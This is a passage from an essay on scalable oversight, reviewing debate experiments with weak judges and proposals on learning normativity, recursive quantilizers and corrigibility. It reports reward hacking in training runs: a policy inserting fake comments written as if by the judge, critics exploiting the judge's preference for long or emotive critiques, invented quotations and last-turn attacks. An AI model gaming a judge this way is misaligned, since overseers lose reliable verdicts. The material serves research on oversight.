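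In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each guess, and k wrong labels do much less damage. If L is the number of mistakes the learner can't avoid with correct labels, the total is at most k + √(k × L) + L, up to constant factors. Suppose one verdict or label in a hundred is wrong over a million rounds, so k is 10,000, and d and L are both 25. The ordinary learner makes around 10,500 mistakes, just over 1 percent, while the debaters could make about 250,000, or 25 percent. The debaters can do so much worse because a wrong verdict can make them discard the only argument that would have shown them the answer, whereas a wrong label misinforms the ordinary learner about only one round.

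In another example, a correct judge's verdict matches the right answer in three debates out of four when the debaters choose their arguments at random. The debaters can then follow the majority of past verdicts, and they will make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however long they continue. If a third of the verdicts are wrong whatever the debaters say, only half (two thirds of three quarters) will match the right answer. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

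Competition can lead to mistakes even when every verdict is correct. If Bob aims to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, every strategy is equally good for him, because in the worst case he loses them all. He may then respond in a way that lets Alice win with a false answer, and she has no reason to change it. In one small example, this produces mistakes in at least a quarter of rounds on average. Counting only the losses Bob could have avoided reduces the mistakes to at most 1.5 in total, but developers would have to know which debates he could have won.

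Even this correction isn't always enough. Lechner and colleagues describe a question on which the judge's verdict reveals the right answer whatever the debaters say. Two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake on it, but opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, indefinitely, and still count as playing optimally. Alice tries to limit her losses in the worst case, and questions of a different kind could make her lose half her debates anyway, so guessing at random on the easy question doesn't make her worst case any worse.

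This result is weaker than it sounds, because Alice could also remember the last verdict and answer correctly from then on, which would be just as optimal by the same measure. So the goal of winning doesn't guarantee that she learns, but it doesn't prevent it. Training that rewards her on the questions she actually gets would probably lead her to use the verdict.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. These debaters both aim to make few mistakes, and they know in advance which kinds of judge they might face. Developers can't reward that aim directly, since they don't have the right answers either. If they instead rewarded both debaters for the judge's approval, neither would gain anything by pointing out a flaw the judge had missed.

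## What experiments with weak judges show about debate

To test whether rewarding debaters for winning is good enough, researchers use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't.

### Trials without training

The first trials used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with short supporting quotations. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and the arguments. Quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes.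 Judges who saw both rounds of arguments were right 72.2 percent of the time, against 74.8 percent for judges who saw only the story and quotations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These judges could look things up in the story, but the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) saw only the arguments and the quotations that the software had confirmed as genuine. The debaters were mostly members of New York University's debate team. Other judges questioned a single *consultant*, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

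The benefit of debate returned when the AI debaters were better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and again hid them from the judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants. The result is decent evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the questions are about short stories and quotations are verified.

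However, AI judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passages, which is useful but has little to do with following a long argument. More rounds did not help either. A weaker AI judge became clearly less accurate after two rounds, while a stronger one stayed about as accurate as before.

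*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these questions, debate beat consultancy, but judges of middling ability did little or no better with debate than alone. The weakest judge did better alone, which fits Irving and Askell's guess that debate harms judges below some threshold. A judge as capable as the debaters also did better alone, perhaps because it had little to learn from them. Cutting debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

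*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which the experiments above did not do, and reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on questions about stories. The researchers still assigned each debater a side, so training could make the model better at arguing but not at choosing an answer.

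### Training on open problems

In a study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answers. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. Each exchange went as follows.

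1. The policy, as Alice, solves a problem. Her private reasoning stays hidden.
2. The same model, as Bob, reads her written solution and criticises it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether her final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes she gets, and Bob's is the rest. Six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25.

A baseline run left Bob out. Another run, meant to give a rough upper bound, rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which the other runs used only to measure results.

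| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, a small gain of two percentage points, and there was only one run with true answers. The stability probably matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks to stop training there.

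Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by how well its verdicts correlated with the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A judge who approves everything therefore scores 0, even if most answers are right. The judge's score fell steadily without Bob but held up for much longer with him.

In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop these tricks.

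To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower training would delay reward hacking even if Bob were useless. But it wouldn't easily explain why Alice became better at mathematics than she ever was in the baseline, so Bob probably did contribute. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same amount of training for Alice would show how much he contributed.

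Training on a fifth of the problems made reward hacking start sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy that discovers a weakness on a few problems can exploit it on all of them, which would be a problem for any scheme that relies on the judge failing only occasionally.

### A weaker judge and another round

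Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems alone. Reward hacking came faster, and one critique from Bob protected against it less than before.

A third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, made up for much of this. Accuracy with the weakened judge was then nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critique alone. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. This is the best evidence so far that more rounds of debate can compensate for a judge who can do less checking.

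The arguments in the debates were often poor. Bob invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals. Alice replied with capitals and accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details after hearing both sides. Alice's reply may have mainly cancelled out Bob's bluffing, rather than helping the judge follow the solution to a greater depth.

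### Critics who exploit the judge

Bob could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a set length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although at 150 Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

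A critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 150 words, so the word limit is an odd substitute for a better judge. A critic can point to one wrong line in very few words but may need several pages to explain why a whole approach fails.

Instructions did not restrain Bob either. One prompt told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training he behaved the same way under both, because he earned reward only when the judge doubted her. The incentives could also override bad instructions. When researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she began ignoring the instruction about a fifth of the way through training and solved problems normally.

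Another training experiment in 2026, also on mathematics, had more trouble with its critic. A 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 played both debaters, and a weaker model judged. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version, the critic learned to agree at first and then attack in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

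Kenton and colleagues think their own results differed partly because of the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its easier dataset, so the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all the policy's parameters. I suspect the length of the critiques mattered at least as much.

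The Qwen critic could also write up to 768 tokens, several times the length of the longest critique Bob could write without a penalty. Before the word limits, Bob behaved much like that critic.

A proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. It rejects almost everything, but correct solutions still receive twice as much reward on average, so training favours them. This may be enough to make the proposer better at mathematics, but it doesn't help someone who needs the judge's verdict on a particular solution or wants to use the critic as an assistant.

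In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train Bob alone. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge. This resembles the critics that could detect flaws in summaries but not state them, though here the judge may also have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

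### How much does one critique achieve?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges' verdicts without training any model on them. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, while in consultancies only the proposer spoke. The weaker judge saw the whole problem in both cases.

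The table shows the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through their own check.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Own checks, consultancy | Own checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
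| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. Neither of the last two results differed significantly from zero.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to separate these explanations from general ability. But a judge who stops checking once a critic has spoken is a serious problem for debate in particular, because the proofs rely on the judge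 to check the disputed step and let the judge ignore nearly everything else.

Most of the gain from debate came from the critic's opening statement. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter scheme with one answer, one critique and one verdict, though they note that later speeches might still matter in training.

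Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for such effects in 2026 with a cheap imitation of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. With the solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the chance of keeping the one ranked r is

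P(r) = (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every draw is ranked r or lower, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw is ranked below r. The chance of selecting the judge's favourite is 2 percent with one draw, 18 percent with ten and 33 percent with 20. Taking more draws therefore imitates stronger training, and the researchers can use the same method for critiques and replies.

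On programming problems, drawing more samples against the judge alone made the proposer more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Both additions also helped on logic puzzles. On proofs in Lean, the critic helped but the reply reduced accuracy. Letting the proposer think longer worked better there than debate.

Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on average. In some programming problems, stronger critics found a numerical counterexample that weaker ones missed, but in others no critic found one. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

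This seems to conflict with early tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which critics that did not train alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than the baseline. The amount of training may explain the difference. Choosing among 20 solutions favours those that happen to get past a critic, but it can't give the proposer a habit that works on every problem. Over thousands of training steps, Alice can learn what a fixed critic misses. A single prompted critic could therefore work well for improving verdicts on finished work but still be a poor opponent in training.

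### When the gap keeps growing

People whose judgement reaches only a fixed depth will fall further behind as AI systems improve, so it matters how well debate works as the gap in ability grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four oversight games, in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in Elo rating, a measure of skill based on wins and losses. Success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

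Stronger debaters made judges *more* accurate in the trials by Khan and colleagues. These results are compatible, because those debaters could not fake quotations and the judge mainly had to compare passages. The truthful side's advantage can grow with the debaters' skill while the evidence is easy to check, then shrink once the evidence becomes too difficult for the judge.

### Weakness and depth

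None of these trials tests a fixed depth limit directly. Hiding a story from the judge removes information that better reasoning can't replace. A smaller model has less knowledge, makes more mistakes on easy steps and has biases such as a preference for long answers. A person with a depth limit may have none of these faults within that limit.

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of judge. Suppose one judge makes mistakes on 2 percent of steps, wherever they occur in an argument, and another checks the first 20 steps without error but can't check any after that. The table shows how likely each is to check a whole argument correctly.

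| Steps in the argument | Errs on 2% of steps | Checks only 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 100% |
| 40 | 45% | 0% |
| Average | 64% | 67% |

The averages are nearly equal, but training would affect these judges very differently. If step 35 is wrong, the first judge has a 98 percent chance of noticing the error when they reach it. The second judge never gets that far if they always start from the beginning, so a policy could learn to put every flaw after step 20. Debate should help the second judge far more, because a critic can point them directly to step 35.

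Most of the trials also have the judge read the whole debate. Anthropic (2023) describes a version in which the judge evaluates a whole dialogue instead of a single point of disagreement. This version should be less brittle, but some questions would take a great deal of work to settle, and others might be impossible. A judge who reads everything doesn't get the main advantage that the theorems offer to someone with little checking depth.

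In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's instructions reduced that advantage further. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was valid. Even if Bob found a wrong step, the judge still had to consider whether the answer was right anyway, which could mean solving the problem.

Shorter steps did not help by themselves. When Kenton and colleagues had Alice number her steps and keep each one brief, without adding a critic, her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then declined faster. They suspect the formatting rules distracted her from the mathematics. Another possible explanation is that the judge had more steps to skim and no critic to point out which one needed attention.

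These experiments cover the meta-level and the strategic level even less well. An extra round of debate about mathematics doesn't test whether a judge can weigh competing values. Because the judge never changed during the training runs, the results can't show how much a more strategic judge would help.

### An experiment that changes only depth

A better experiment could use long calculations in which every line is equally easy, such as the running total of the 243 savings in the water plan. A program would determine whether each line was right. The judge would be the same model throughout and could open only k lines before giving a verdict. Opening a line would also reveal the total above it, so the judge could check that line without reading the rest.

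If one of the 243 lines is wrong, a judge who opens k of them at random finds it with probability k/243. If an honest critic names the wrong line, as in cross-examination, the judge needs to open only that line.

| Lines the judge may open | Judge alone | Critic names the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 4% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 100% |
| 200 | 82% | 100% |

These predictions assume a judge who makes no mistakes on single lines, so real results would probably be lower. If accuracy with a critic still rose steeply with k, the judge would need more context than one line, and the logarithmic reading in the theorems would be a poor guide to practice.

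Researchers would then train a policy at each value of k, with and without a critic, and record where its errors occurred. If the judge always opened the first k lines, training without a critic should move the errors to later lines, while training with one should make them rarer everywhere. Every run would need the same learning rate, amount of proposer training and word limits. Another comparison would use a judge who can open every line but gives wrong verdicts at random, just often enough to match the limited judge's accuracy before training. Any difference that appeared during training would then come from the kind of limit, not from the judge's overall weakness.

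Researchers need to test the meta-level separately, with a judge who can check every line but sees only the first one, two, three or four moves of a debate. The report on appointment reminders would suit this test if some versions contained a real error and others only a spurious objection. Otherwise a judge who always believed the last speaker could appear to judge well. To test strategic level, researchers could keep k fixed, tell some judges where the policy had hidden its errors in earlier rounds of training, and tell others that the policy would adapt to judges who knew this.

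People could take part in the same experiments, but a time limit would be a poor way to control how deeply they judge. In pilot tests for the single-turn trial, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy. A person with twice as long may check more lines or reread the same ones. Hiding all but k lines would at least limit them to checking k lines.

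## Feedback about feedback: learning at levels people cannot reach

A learner can't tell from ratings alone how to interpret them, so developers would have to supply that knowledge. Abram Demski would rather have people teach the system how to read their feedback. A judge could tell it that a water plan is bad, and that approvals given late on a Friday should count for little. The system would then need to know how much weight to give the remark about Fridays, and people could teach it that too.

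Demski calls this *learning normativity*. In *Normativity* (2020), he defines normativity as everything we would find out if we kept unpacking the word "should" forever.

### Why there is no top level

Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) starts from the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a system is doing in training. Nobody can write a loss function that perfectly captures what people want, and strong optimisation exploits the errors. Researchers can instead let the system learn people's values from feedback, but then they need a rule for turning feedback into values. That rule can also be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing more behaviour won't correct it. If the system learns this rule too, researchers need another rule for how it should learn it.

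Demski concludes that the system should learn at every level. The first three levels below follow his description, and the fourth continues the pattern.

| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The work | This water plan is bad. |
| 2 | What makes work good | A drought reserve matters more than a small rise in bills. |
| 3 | How to learn what people value | When a hurried judge approves a long plan, don't assume that they like all of it. |
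| 4 | How to choose between ways of learning values | Prefer the one whose conclusions people accept after a second look, even if another predicts their ratings better. |

A system that handled all the levels might seem to be a new top level, with the same problem. Demski replies by comparing the levels to an infinite queue. Adding someone at the back changes the queue's ordering from ω to ω + 1, but not the number of people in it, because ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. He wants a level like ℵ₀, which already includes whatever oversees it.

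One commenter objected that such a system still needs some fixed assumptions, so it can't revise everything. Demski accepts this and compares the fixed part to computer hardware, which stays the same but can run any program. The comparison slightly understates the fixed part's influence, because a learner has to favour some conclusions before it sees any evidence, whereas hardware doesn't favour one program over another.

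Demski's main example is language, which children learn to use correctly even though nobody can state all the rules and everybody makes mistakes. In a 2021 review of the agenda, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy object that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. They add that systems that examine themselves may reach different conclusions. Both points matter more for values, because people's disagreements about values go beyond style.

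### Three requirements

Two of Demski's criteria are especially important when judges have a depth limit. The system must be able to learn at all levels, so that any formula can be corrected. It must also share what it learns between levels, because people "can only give explicit feedback at so many meta-levels". Without sharing, the system would stay uncertain about the higher levels, and this would spoil learning at the lower ones, because a system can't learn from a rating if it has no idea what ratings mean.

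Finally, people must be able to criticise the whole process by which the system reaches an answer, including how it handles criticism. Demski shows why with a two-part system. One part makes predictions, and the other learns from people which predictions come from bad reasoning. People can correct the first part's reasoning but not the second's, which is just as likely to go wrong.

A reader suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and sometimes modifies itself. Demski didn't think the problem would take many years to solve, but he was unsure how a system should update on new evidence if its hypotheses include views on how to assess hypotheses. How much the system trusts a hypothesis can then depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis.

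### What if people fail at level six?

Rohin Shah doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels, because they overlook things that would be obvious in a particular case. For example, a judge might accept the rule "trust the more experienced auditor" but immediately reject it on hearing that the more experienced auditor owns shares in the company.

Demski replied that the system must be able to *accept* feedback at every level, but people don't have to supply it. In the comments on Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Shah asked what use that ability was if the feedback never came, and whether Demski would be happy with the same proposal capped at level five if people couldn't give feedback at level six or above.

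Demski said that some versions of this discovery would change his mind. But if people fail at level six only because they can't keep so many levels in mind, he wants the system to reason as if it had the feedback they would give with more working memory, to the extent that people agree the extra memory would make them better judges.

This is different from continuing the pattern in people's verdicts. If those verdicts were right 95 percent of the time at level one, 80 percent at level three and 60 percent at level five, the pattern would suggest that people are close to guessing at level six, and a system that continued it would guess too. Demski warns that such extrapolation copies "human ineptitude", even though it fits the evidence.

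His answer works best when memory is what limits people's judgement, and the experiments on nested beliefs suggest that it sometimes is. To test the system, researchers could train it on hurried verdicts, then check its predictions against verdicts from people given notes, diagrams and an afternoon to think.

More memory would not give a person an opinion about something they had never considered, such as how to choose between ways of weighing droughts against bills. The system would have to supply an answer, and many different answers might fit everything people had told it. People's behaviour alone would not show whether they had no view or just had too many levels to keep in mind.

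Shah and Demski disagree less than the question about level six suggests. Shah agreed that a research goal shouldn't specify a fixed number of levels. In a discussion with Shimi, Demski said that people should stop teaching once the system has learned enough, whatever level that involves, and that "most of the point is learning at a few levels". Their main disagreement is about whether this requires a new kind of training.

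### How feedback could reach higher levels

Shah also couldn't see how feedback at one level would inform the others, and Demski described several ways it could. A useful test of these ideas is the case of the hurried judges who trained the water critic and marked every criticism about totals "unclear".

People's habits are some evidence of what they approve of. If they regularly reason in a certain way at one level, the system can infer that they probably endorse that reasoning at the next. Demski adds that the system should learn caution from habits that people disown. With the hurried judges, the system would infer that people think totals are unimportant. For it to learn caution here, somebody would have to notice the habit and disown it, and these judges haven't noticed it.

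Some advice applies at every level. For example, people can teach the system to account for its own uncertainty, or to reject any line of reasoning that aims to control its own reward. This is the most promising route, because nobody has to make a judgement at level six. But general advice mostly rules out bad reasoning, and the system can't learn from it how much a drought reserve is worth.

The system must also be too compact to store a separate set of skills for every level, so that a correction at level three changes parts it uses at other levels too. But mistakes would spread the same way. A system that learned from hurried ratings to neglect totals in plans might also neglect them when it weighs the evidence about a judge.

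A correction at level three is an example of the level-four skill of making such corrections. Good judgement at level five should approve of that skill, good judgement at level six should approve of that level-five judgement, and so on. The correction is weaker evidence about each higher level, because more combinations of rules fit it. If ten level-four rules would have produced the same correction, and each would be approved under ten level-five rules, 100 combinations fit. If each level-five rule would in turn be approved under ten level-six rules, 1,000 combinations fit.

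### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's proposed mechanism is built from *quantilizers*, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer needs a source of options that rarely produces a catastrophe. It ranks the options by a given rule and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 ordinary water plans and q = 0.01, it would pick one of the ten highest-ranked plans. Always taking the top plan would favour whichever one the ranking rule overrates most.

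In the recursive version, the options are question-answering systems. Each can answer ordinary questions, supply a rule for ranking other systems, or propose a source of new systems.

1. People supply the first source of systems and the first ranking rule, which turns their explicit feedback into scores.
2. A quantilizer selects systems from that source.
3. Developers train a model, D₁, to produce similar systems at lower cost.
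4. They draw two systems from D₁. One supplies a new ranking rule, the other a new source, and a quantilizer selects again. Developers train D₂ to imitate the result.
5. They repeat this until another round makes no difference, or stop earlier for safety.

No system ranks itself. People give feedback on the systems' answers, code and individual reasoning steps, so a ranking rule can mark down a right answer that a system reached in a bad way.

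Recursive quantilizers depend less than amplification does on how well people divide questions, because people can also criticise human ways of reasoning and let the system find better ones. But recursive quantilizers lose the protection of having a person make each decision.

### How the risk bound runs out

If a fraction c of the source is catastrophic, the worst case is that all of it ranks in the top q. The risk from one selection is therefore limited:

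P(catastrophe) ≤ c / q

With c = 0.000001 and q = 0.01, the risk is at most 0.0001, so selection may have made it 100 times larger. If the selected systems then serve as the next source and nothing else improves, the risk may grow 100 times again.

| Rounds | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 |

A bound of 1 means that the guarantee no longer holds, though a catastrophe still isn't certain. Milder selection delays this, and with q = 0.5 the bound passes 1 after 20 rounds. In both cases the guarantee stops holding when the rounds together have selected about one option in a million, which is the share of catastrophes in the original source.

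Demski hopes that each round would produce systems that are better at recognising catastrophes, so that the next source is much safer. He tentatively suggests requiring every round to halve the risk. The first round's systems may carry a risk of one in 10,000, so the total would stay below 0.0002. But halving the risk is a lot to ask, because with q = 0.01 the next source could contain at most one catastrophe in two million. It would have to be 200 times safer than the systems that proposed it, and those same systems would be estimating the risk. Demski doesn't know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

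He also worries that one bad ranking rule can lead to the selection of a bad system, which then supplies the next ranking rule or source, and that nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects this. Another worry is that many wrong value systems may be as coherent as the right one and preserve themselves just as well. Suppose one system in a billion has the right values and ten in a billion have stable wrong ones. Finding the right one requires a q of about one in a billion, so c is ten times q and the bound fails in the first round.

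Demski's partial remedy is to sample small changes to a system that is already good. But even a small change can be disastrous later, for instance if the system keeps its values but comes to prefer a successor with opposite values. By the time he published the proposal, he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

### Can early feedback lock in a bad reading?

Shah saw a dilemma for any system that learns how to read feedback. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of reading all later feedback. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at reading feedback.

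Demski's solution is to restart training whenever people have added enough new feedback, pooling it with the old. The first ranking rule interprets the whole pool naively and helps produce D₁. Systems from D₁ interpret the same pool a little better and help produce D₂, and the interpretation keeps improving in later rounds. It makes no difference when each piece of feedback arrived. No later system can ignore a complaint before it has had any effect, because the naive rule has already used it to help produce D₁. Frequent restarts would take far too many resources, and Demski offers them only as proof that the dilemma can be resolved.

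Shah still thought the earliest feedback would determine D₁. Demski answered that all the feedback so far would determine it, and they didn't discuss it further. Demski seems right about the order of feedback, but restarting doesn't help if the first rule makes the same mistake in interpreting feedback every time.

In his own example, the first rule counts explicit ratings and ignores written comments. Suppose the water judges later explain in writing that by "unclear" they meant "I had no time to check". The first rule ignores the explanation at every restart, and D₁ benefits from it only if its systems have learned from other data to use comments. Otherwise the judges have to change their ratings.

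Without restarts, the danger is greater. Demski warns that a partly trained system could easily stop listening to people on important matters where it is sure they are mistaken.

### A reading that is good enough for now

Shah prefers to start with a good-enough way of interpreting feedback and revise it as systems grow. He points out that training with a simple rule can still produce a system with a subtler understanding. For example, developers might model people's choices with the Boltzmann formula and still get a language model that takes account of context when it reads an instruction. Demski objects that the formula treats the most common choice as the best one. That assumption is wrong wherever mistakes outnumber correct choices, as with the judge who picked the flawed answer 55 percent of the time.

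Under Shah's plan, each system must preserve some property as it learns or helps build its successor. One candidate is *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. Demski doubts that anyone can specify this at a finite level, because a corrigible system should also be cautious about whether it is corrigible.

More recently, Nayebi has tried to specify it anyway in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which ranks five fixed objectives in strict order: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that this ranking makes an agent corrigible in a formal game where a person may switch it off. The proof shows that a finite list can be enough once somebody has defined truth and impact correctly, but Demski's worry is about those definitions.

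*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that it has no reason to resist updates. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block updates without penalty, and that prediction also sets its reward when it accepts them. The method extends to any new agents the agent creates, and it worked in two small grid worlds. This would let people revise Shah's plan, but they would still have to notice what needs revising.

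Shah also suggests a more cautious property. A classifier checks whether a situation is on a list of approved ones, and a safe default policy takes over if it isn't. Developers lengthen the list as they gain confidence. If the list is too short, people will notice that the system fails to do its job.

For water plans, the list might include any plan with up to 20 savings, since a judge can check that many. The plan with 243 savings would trigger the default policy. But if the same savings were split into 13 smaller plans, each would pass, and together they would use up the reserve. The list therefore has to account for the combined effect of approved actions, which a judge with little checking depth will find hard to assess.

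This dispute stems from a disagreement about how capable a system a method must work for. Shah agrees that any fixed interpretation would break down in a powerful enough system, but he expects one to hold for systems well beyond human ability. Those systems could then help people design the next one. Demski replies that developers would have to know how capable a system is, and that its performance can mislead them about this. For example, GPT-3 imitated weak writers as well as strong ones, so it often seemed less able than it was. Shah later said he would rely on techniques that still work after large increases in data and computing power, which developers can measure more easily than intelligence.

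### Working out what a message implies

In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposes that an AI system should treat feedback as a message that someone chose in order to be understood.

In a game of the kind he describes, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square. She can tell Bob only "red", "round" or "blue". Taken literally, "red" leaves Bob with two equally likely objects. But if Alice had the circle, she would have said "round", which identifies it, so "red" must mean the triangle.

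Wentworth turns this into a series of updates. Let X be the object and M the message, and let P₀ be Bob's literal reading. Each further reading assumes that Alice chose the best message for the reading before it:

Pₖ₊₁(X | M) ∝ P(M is the message that makes X most likely under Pₖ | X) × P₀(X | M)

The sign ∝ means that Bob rescales the results to add up to one. In this game P₁ already gives the triangle a probability of 1, and P₂ is the same as P₁. Even in an endless series of "Bob thinks that Alice thinks", the steps after the first therefore change nothing.

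It stops there only if Alice reasons as Bob expects. If she picks a true message at random, she says "red" half the time when she has the circle. Bob is then wrong in a third of the cases where he hears "red", although he feels certain. He makes the same mistake as the pedagogic robot paired with a literal person. Wentworth accepts that people don't reliably think through many levels, and would replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of how people choose their words.

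Wentworth hopes the approach will tolerate errors. If its model of people is close enough, the system could work out what they meant and correct the model. It could even treat its own code as a message and repair small bugs in it. Wentworth says this solves almost none of the core problems of alignment. Demski objected that the approach fixes one model of communication in advance, and that the system might never get beyond that model. Wentworth largely agreed, and said that essentially no theory showed it could.

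### Stopping early

Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, asks whether a system needs many levels. He gives the example of flashing his headlights to get another driver to check their own. He expects the driver to ask why he flashed, and to realise that he expected them to ask. Steiner counts four layers of one person modelling another, and no one needs a fifth. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought most people can keep track of only five or six layers "under the best of circumstances".

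One option is to look for a model of people that no further level would change, much as Demski looks for a point where another round changes nothing. The other is to stop after a few levels without losing much. The innermost model can be crude because each later one corrects it, and by the fourth level this may hardly matter.

Whether this works depends on how much each further level changes the answer. In the guessing game, later steps hardly change the guess, so stopping at three is fine. In the exchange about appointment reminders, every further move reversed the verdict, so a judge could not safely stop at any point. Developers could check which case they have by adding one more level on a sample of questions, at least up to the highest level people can manage.

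Steiner himself worries that the recursion of preferences about preferences may grow instead of settling. In communication, each deeper model is a simpler part of the one around it, but each further level of preferences seems to need a larger model that contains the person. In his later *New year, new research agenda post*, he still aims for a principled way to model people that includes their preferences about how to be modelled, a goal he calls highly ambitious.

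### Letting people correct anything

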